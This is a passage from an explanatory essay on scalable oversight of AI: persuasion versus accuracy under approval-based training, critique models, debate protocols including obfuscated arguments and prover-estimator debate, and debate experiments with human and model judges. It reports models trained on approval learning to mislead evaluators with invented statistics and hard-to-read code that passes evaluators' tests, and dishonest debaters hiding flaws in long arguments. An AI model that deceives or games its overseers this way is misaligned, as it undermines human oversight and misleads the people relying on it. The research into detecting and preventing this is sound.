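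Kim and Lee call the translator faithful when its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8 per cent of the time. Matching the answer is a much weaker condition than reporting how the solver reached it. A translation is an explanation written after the fact, like those Wick and Thompson's program produced for expert systems. It may help someone decide whether 45 is right while hiding a recurring flaw in how the solver reasons. Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they did not test them with people.

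Another approach is to reward the reasoning steps themselves. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains language models on chess, where a chess program can check individual claims about a position. The model first learns to state its reasoning in a fixed format, and training then puts most weight on the kinds of claim it gets wrong most often. Rewarding only the answer can make answers more accurate while leaving the reasoning inaccurate or incomplete, and this method avoids that trade-off. But it needs a way to check each claim, and few subjects have an equivalent of a chess program.

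### Approval can come from clarity or persuasion

Tests with a weaker reader usually count how often the reader accepts or reaches the right answer. In ordinary training on human preferences, the reward is closer to plain approval. If a, c and w again stand for the model's accuracy and people's acceptance of its right and wrong answers, its approval rate is

ac + (1 − a)w.

Suppose the model's accuracy, a, is 0.5, and the reader approves 70 per cent of its correct answers (c = 0.7) and 40 per cent of its wrong ones (w = 0.4). The overall approval rate is then 55 per cent. If the model makes its wrong answers more convincing and w rises to 0.65, approval rises to 67.5 per cent. To gain as much by being right more often, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50 per cent to about 92. On hard problems, persuasion may be much easier to learn than accuracy.

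Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the reading task, they tried one grader trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

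The researchers then had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
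| Reading, general grader | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, a model supported its answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. In programming, the trained model's faulty programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

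Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models' answers improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Problems with the experiment

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the graders saw only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the story, they could judge the argument only by how it sounded. The model being trained usually saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its arguments more convincing.

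Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general grader, giving both the grader and the model the full story. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and training no longer raised the reward while lowering correctness. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the full story produced most of the gain.

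Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not run the human evaluation again, so they have not shown that the retrained model misleads people less. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same flaw, with about 30 per cent of its problem descriptions cut short. Its programs also had a strict length limit, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

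Wen's percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but they show what can happen when a grader cannot check an answer. An overseer of a much more capable model may be unable to check its answers even with access to the whole story. Unlike Wen's model, the more capable one may be able to produce the correct answer, so it could also get approval without misleading the overseer.

Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of their training in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's approval. The verifier became harder to fool in some respects, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. That comparison came from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or grown tired. In the main method, the helpful prover lost reward for a convincing wrong solution, a penalty the researchers could apply only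 because they had the answers to every problem. They suggest that a model trained this way on many subjects might keep writing checkable solutions where no answers are available, but they trained on a single set of school problems and did not test this.

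## When a model can recognise an error but cannot show it to a judge

Training a model to write for a weaker reader works best when the researchers already know which answers are right. When they don't, an overseer can ask a model to look for mistakes in an answer. This helps only if the model can point out a mistake in a way the overseer can check, and a model may correctly judge that an answer is wrong without being able to show the overseer why.

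### Measuring what critiques leave out

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models of five sizes to summarise one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques of it. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Each model learned all these tasks together, so any knowledge it used to judge a summary should also have been available when it wrote a critique.

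The researchers compared three abilities on one scale. For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, the model also wrote a critique of each answer. A person then judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

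One measure of quality was how often people preferred the chosen answer to an unselected one from the same model. A random choice scores 50 per cent, and a perfect one scores at most 75. If choosing by discrimination gave 62 per cent and choosing by critique gave 57, the 5-point gap would suggest that the model's judgement draws on something its critiques don't mention.

Choosing by either method usually beat taking a single answer. The gap between discrimination and critique depended on the task.

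| Task | What a critique points out | Discrimination minus critique |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw | Positive |
| Making every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that is still false | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit | Negative |
| Answering questions about a passage | A question answered wrongly | Negative |

For summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between their ability to recognise errors and their ability to point them out in a critique was about the same at every size.

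A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has a reason it fails to give. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, which is a useful clue but not a criticism of the answer. The person who checks the critique also raises the critique score somewhat, because a model can try an objection it is unsure of and let the person reject it. This could produce a negative gap.

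Even incomplete critiques were useful. People looking for flaws in summaries written to mislead found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time without help and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques. The share of their objections that were valid hardly changed.

Later critic models have worked on harder material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and another copy criticised it. The critic recorded whether it agreed with the solution before writing its argument. The researchers could then compare the critic's verdict with what a weaker model, acting as judge, learned from the argument. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In the other two, its verdicts were hardly more accurate than the judge's own, and the judge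 tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

A good objection gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which a program fails. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The study also did not repeat the 2022 measurement, so it leaves open whether the gap has closed. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which critics helped people find flaws in model-written code but sometimes invented problems.

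### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An objection may need checking too. A judge who hears that a proof fails at a certain line may be unable to tell whether it does, and the proof's author may have a good reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the two sides keep arguing until they disagree about something the judge can settle.

In their procedure, two models, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Nobody tells either model which answer to defend.

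Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The right answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,500. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. If she gives 41,540 for the lower half and 36,960 for the upper, Bob disputes the lower half, where the right figure is 41,538. Alice has to split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds of this they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can check Alice's addition and do a simple test on that number without counting the primes.

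If Alice had given the right answer and the right figures throughout, Bob could not have successfully disputed anything. The judge sees only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument, but it is good evidence because Bob chose the weakest point at every turn.

Irving and colleagues hoped this would also work when the judge doesn't understand the subject. They imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is wrong, and Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, but Alice and Bob can narrow their disagreement to a single logical inference. The judge may be able to check the form of that inference without knowing what its terms refer to.

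### What a limited judge can settle

To prove something about the procedure, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means the number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge considers | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
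|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One statement by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement by Alice and a reply by Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she can find a statement that survives every possible reply. The last row covers exchanges whose length can grow polynomially with the question. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every such problem has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that any PSPACE problem can be written in the form shown in the last row.

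This is striking because the judge needs very little computation compared with what solving the problem may take. But the result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take an exponential amount of computation, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments must show whether debate works with people. They are particularly worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe.

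### A long argument that is wrong somewhere

Real debaters have limited computing power, but in the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when he doesn't.

They had been running debates about physics problems with people as the debaters and judges, changing the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. For example, debaters could make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The solution for models is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question that copy later. But the researchers had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments, which work like this:

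1. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. One of its 100 steps is wrong, and neither debater knows which.
2. The honest debater has good separate grounds for knowing that the conclusion is false.
3. The judge has time to check only one step, so the honest debater has to choose one to dispute.
4. The choice is a guess, and 99 times out of 100 the step turns out to be correct. The judge sides with the dishonest debater.

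RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is a simple example. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of those two claims about its factors is false. If an honest debater could always tell which one, it could find the factors by asking about smaller and smaller ranges.

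Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two statements is false, but nobody knows which. Splitting each statement the same way gives four statements, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, each more than 99 per cent likely to be true.

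To combine these probabilities, a judge also needs to know how the steps depend on one another. If 100 steps are each 99 per cent likely to be true and are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the judge should doubt the conclusion. Each step in the recipe is also 99 per cent likely to be true, but exactly one is false, so the chance that they are all true is zero. If the steps were instead either all true or all false, with the same probability for each step, the chance would be 99 per cent.

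Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because a judge would have to check 95 of 100 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single flaw. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person checks parts of a model's argument. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but human error also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. A person with an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step would reject a sound 100-step argument about 63 per cent of the time if they checked every step.

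The judge also cannot reject a long argument whenever the opponent claims it has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can make the same claim about a true argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. One had about 30 points when less than half of it was written out.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it isn't clear how often such arguments would work in other fields. UK AISI's 2025 paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need.

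One way to avoid the problem is to give up narrowing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents procedures that let an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

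### Knowledge that nobody can check

Debate also depends on an argument that people can follow. Christiano has a related worry about knowledge that a model uses but that training cannot reliably extract. He calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. Other information is inaccessible.

For example, developers can train a model to predict how senators will vote, because the votes are public. To predict them well, the model may need to know what the senators have privately agreed. But the developers cannot check its answers to questions about those agreements, so they can only reward answers for being plausible and consistent.

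This reward might teach the model to report what it has worked out about the agreements, or to work out which answer the developers will believe. A model that understands the developers well can predict their checks, so both strategies can score equally well. Extra consistency checks may not help, because the model can account for those too.

In an obfuscated argument, neither side can find the flaw. When information is inaccessible, however, the model may already have the answer in some form. Sometimes the only argument for that answer is a good record of past predictions, as when someone can tell that one tower of cards will be more stable than another. Christiano doubts that debate alone can bring out such knowledge, but he describes his reasoning as informal and says the problem may be solvable. Training models to describe their own processing, as Li and colleagues did, is at best a partial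 solution, because it covers only what researchers already know how to measure.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to obfuscated arguments by making the honest critic's job easier. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

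Alice, the prover, first answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Each round then works as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

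In the last round, the judge decides the current claim directly. Alice's reward in each round is proportional to

s(z − p),

where p is Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim. The value of s is 1 if Alice calls the estimate too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. The value of z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The judge settles this in the last round, and a random draw from Bob's new estimates settles it in earlier ones. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

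Suppose Alice uses the 100-step argument with one hidden flaw, divided into ten parts of ten steps. Bob says that exactly one part is flawed but doesn't know which, so he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Alice picks a part. Bob says it has a 10 per cent chance of containing one flawed step and is otherwise sound, so each of its steps is 99 per cent likely to hold.

Alice picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low. If the judge finds the step correct, she gains 0.01, and if it is the flawed one, she loses 0.99. She doesn't know where the flaw is, so her average gain is

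0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Under the earlier rules, the same trick would have won her 99 per cent of the debates.

Bob needs his estimates of how the parts depend on one another because, if he treated the ten parts as independent, his figures would imply a 35 per cent chance that the whole argument is sound (0.9¹⁰). That would contradict his earlier estimate that the conclusion is false, and Alice could profit from the contradiction.

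### What the new procedure guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some version of Bob with moderately more computation can limit her average reward to roughly what she earns by giving correct answers. They also prove that if Alice is honest, knows the answers to her own subclaims and has a stable argument, she earns at least a certain minimum on average, however much computation Bob uses. Together, these results mean that Alice does best by answering correctly.

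An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims cause only small errors in its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears if a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong. In the worst case, a quarter of them are always wrong, chosen at random. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4, but the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4.

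Stability protects an honest Alice. Without it, Bob could deny a true conclusion and then give every subclaim a probability only slightly too low, so that no single estimate would be wrong enough to bring him a large penalty.

It also determines how much the procedure saves. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Six rounds with five subclaims each produce 15,625 small claims. If all five subclaims must hold every time, ρ is 5 and training needs about 15,625 debates, so the procedure saves nothing. If all five are true but any three would be enough, ρ is 5/3 and training needs about 21 debates.

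The procedure therefore works much better for conclusions that rest on several pieces of evidence than for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the procedure rejects the claim, which is safe but loses a correct answer.

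The guarantee has other limits. The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice each round can have only a few. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. The results hold on average over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

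*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) acknowledges that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments. In later discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the procedure did not solve the original examples. The aim in 2020 had been to distinguish long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and rejecting both doesn't do that. Irving added that Bob must know whatever Alice knows, because a stronger Alice could hide flaws from him. The debate is therefore between similar models, and the weaker overseer serves only as the judge.

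### Missing reasons and missing computation

The RSA-2048 example is almost the reverse of what happened with MYCIN. The honest debater can fully support its answer with a test that shows the number is not prime and a proof that the test works. But it lacks the computing power to find the false step in its opponent's argument, and more facts would not help. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was missing a reason that fits in one sentence, and no amount of computation on the program's rules would have recovered it.

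The physics experts sometimes resembled the physicians who could not justify their own rules. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer yet unable to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Experts use concepts that beginners lack, and may trust them because of long experience. Support knowledge is missing in such cases, and prover-estimator debate does not supply it, because an honest Alice must already be able to break her answer into claims that lead to something the judge can decide.

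The gap between discrimination and critique probably includes both cases where the model doesn't state a reason that exists and cases where it has no reason to state. If a model correctly rates a solution to a logical formula as wrong but doesn't name the false clause, the reason is easy to find by checking the clauses one at a time. If it rates a summary as poor because of the writer's style, it may have no reason to give.

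An overseer could begin to separate these cases by giving the critic more time. If the critic then names the false clause, it only needed more computation. If it keeps rating the answer as poor but its objections all prove wrong when checked, its judgement may rest on a pattern it cannot put into words, or on a clue unrelated to whether the answer is right.

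## Debate experiments with people and weaker models as judges

Researchers run debate experiments to find out whether judges recognise the better argument, because theory can only establish when an honest debater ought to win. They use questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. The debaters have some advantage over the judge, and the researchers count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

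Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions before deciding. The researchers normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy represents the ordinary situation in which someone rates a model's answer using only that model's arguments.

### When a quotation can settle the question

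Early experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who had read a short story debated a question about it before a judge who hadn't. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and the debaters could show the judge certified quotations from them, as Michael describes in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent when they heard no arguments.

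Judges in this kind of experiment also tend to do better when the debaters are more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports this pattern for models trained by debating copies of themselves. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports it after improving the debaters' instructions. But in preliminary trials, Arnesen's group also saw the pattern in comparison procedures that lacked debate's distinctive features, so having an opponent may not explain all of the improvement.

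The judge's job is unusually easy when the debaters can quote from a hidden text. If the question is whether a character stole a letter, the honest debater can quote the sentence in which she takes it, and the judge only has to read that sentence. A dishonest debater, however skilled, can't quote a sentence that isn't in the story.

An advantage in knowledge or skill is different from access to hidden text. Two physicians can read the same patient's record and disagree about whether to give gentamicin, and a judge can't settle the disagreement by reading the record. The judge needs reasons and the ability to assess them. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate without hidden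 text, on subjects including mathematics, programming and logic. They found little benefit over having the judge answer directly.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. They chose 121 claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific papers, and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. In each session, a person judged a claim true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, then judged the claim again. The study collected 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

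| Procedure and judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy helped sceptics but made people with mainstream views do worse. Debate's final lead over consultancy was therefore 15 points among people with mainstream views and less than 5 points among sceptics, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

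The debaters could cite reference documents that the judge had not read, so part of their advantage again came from access to a text. But both sides could cite evidence, and a citation from a scientific paper is harder for a judge to assess than a line from a story.

Debate also gave people a more realistic idea of how likely they were to be right. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Rahman's judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always saying "50 per cent".

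### When the only adviser is wrong

Rahman's results also show how consultancy does its damage. The table combines the sessions by whether the consultant was arguing for the right answer.

| Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

People accepted the consultant's answer 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent of the time when it was wrong. When the consultant argued against the right answer, about half of the people who had started with that answer gave it up. As in the experiments on explained advice, hearing reasons made people much more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

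A consultant defending a wrong answer has no reason to mention the evidence against it, and a judge who doesn't know the evidence exists can't ask for it. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges in Michael's human consultancies made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence.

Consultancy's low average partly reflects the decision to make the consultant wrong half the time. If a consultant is right with probability a, and people respond as they did to Rahman's, the judge will be right with probability

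0.84a + 0.37(1 − a).

When the consultant is right half the time (a = 0.5), the judge's accuracy is about 60 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for debate. Consultancy would overtake debate if the consultant were right more than about 70 per cent of the time, and a consultant who was right 90 per cent of the time would raise the judge's accuracy to 79 per cent. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether debate would improve on an assistant that is usually right.

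It does matter for catching the assistant's mistakes. At any value of a, these judges would accept 63 per cent of the wrong answers, but in the debates they chose the wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time.

Some researchers prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. This is a fairer test of everyday usefulness, because a model may argue badly for an answer it would not have given itself. Assigning the wrong answer is a better test of what happens when a system is mistaken or dishonest. Neither version shows how judges would do with a neutral summary of the evidence, so it isn't clear how much of debate's benefit comes from having opponents and how much from hearing about both sides.

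### People judging claims about unfamiliar technology

The largest recent study with human judges did not use a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in five experiments. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes, with ten narrower subjects under each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words.

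One pair of statements concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true one says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one says that it paid for exploratory research and later abandoned the idea as unworkable. In the debate, one side describes Concorde's passenger service, and the other replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so they had to decide which debater to believe by judging the arguments.

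Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Random guessing would have produced a far more even split, so the debates probably moved people towards the truth.

The debates did not change the judges' views very much. The judges ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. People who began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked, improved from 20 to 44 per cent correct, so more than half still chose the false statement.

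Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. The changes within each group support this, but the groups started ten points apart. Their final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people.

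Combining judges helped more. After the experiment, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. The groups improved from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, or from 45.8 to 65.3 when more confident people had more say. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

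3p² − 2p³.

A majority vote is more accurate than a single person's judgment only when each person is more than 50% likely to be right. Voting would therefore lower accuracy if the debate had left most people wrong. In a separate experiment, people who discussed a debate with one another were no more accurate afterwards.

Among people who had read a debate, those at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the whole group. Confident people may not be more accurate when debaters exploit their biases, since *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that the most confident judges of manipulated debates were right less than half the time.

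### Whether the benefit carries over to a second question

A judge who picks the right statement may have learned something useful or just sided with the more convincing debater. Carro's group came closest to separating these possibilities in an experiment with 89 people. Each person answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might then have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

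Accuracy was 50.56 per cent on the first question and 58.43 per cent on the second. The experiment does not support the researchers' claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related subjects. They tested whether 58.43 per cent was better than guessing and, after correcting for the number of tests, got a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence that it was. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 67 per cent, so the result is compatible with either a sizeable benefit or none.

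The eight-point rise also does not measure improvement, because the questions asked after the debate were different from those asked before it and may have been easier. Nobody answered the later questions without first reading a debate, so there is no baseline score to compare with.

The researchers also point out that people did about as well on the second question as the other group did on the subject they had just read about. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so this small sample doesn't show that the two results are the same.

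Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret. In all ten topics, the true position is that the technology exists or is making progress, and the researchers required the debaters to argue in line with that general position. A reader who learned only that Concorde carried passengers could answer the question about the crash without following any of the policy reasoning or learning to tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

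A better test would include people who answered the second question without reading a debate. It would also use follow-up questions that people could not answer by remembering a single fact, including some where the more ambitious claim about the technology is false.

### Models as judges

Carro's group gave the same debates to language models. The table shows the results when the researchers did not tell the models to hold any particular belief.

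| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma-3-4B, a small model with public weights, were statistically significant. The evidence is mixed, but it doesn't show that models are worse judges than people. The models' training data probably included most of the facts, so they started with far higher scores than the human judges and had less room to improve. Most models still finished well above the human judges.

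To create judges that were often wrong, the researchers also instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not benefit. The instructions told each model to answer from an assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction more closely than the second.

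Adding more judges of the same kind didn't help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Copies in the minority were much more likely to change their answer than those in the majority, whether or not they were right. Discussion helped panels of seven judges from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58 to 64 per cent.

Rahman's group had more success with model judges, although on different material. Models told to adopt the background and beliefs of particular kinds of people were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates about COVID-19. Models without such instructions were right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the human judges.

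### Using a critic to label answers

A developer could also use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training. Elasky and colleagues tested how accurate those verdicts would be, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a critic's only advantage over the judge was skill. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer explained and defended its own answer.

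They measured the labels by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. For each verdict, precision P is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall R is the share of the answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score is

2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 per cent of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything will be 70 per cent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.41.

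The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, based on a review of their written responses.

| Debater and judge | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
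| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B (programs) | 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. With a simpler instruction to the judge, however, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

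Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In debate theory, later rounds narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, but these judges could often check the first objection directly.

In an update the following month, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say that debate succeeds when the judge's capability passes a threshold. That capability can't simply be the ability to solve the problem, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13 per cent of its puzzles alone and benefited greatly from a critic, while GPT-OSS-20B solved 59 per cent of its programming problems and did not. Checking a specific objection seems to be a skill partly separate from solving the problem.

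### Training the debaters

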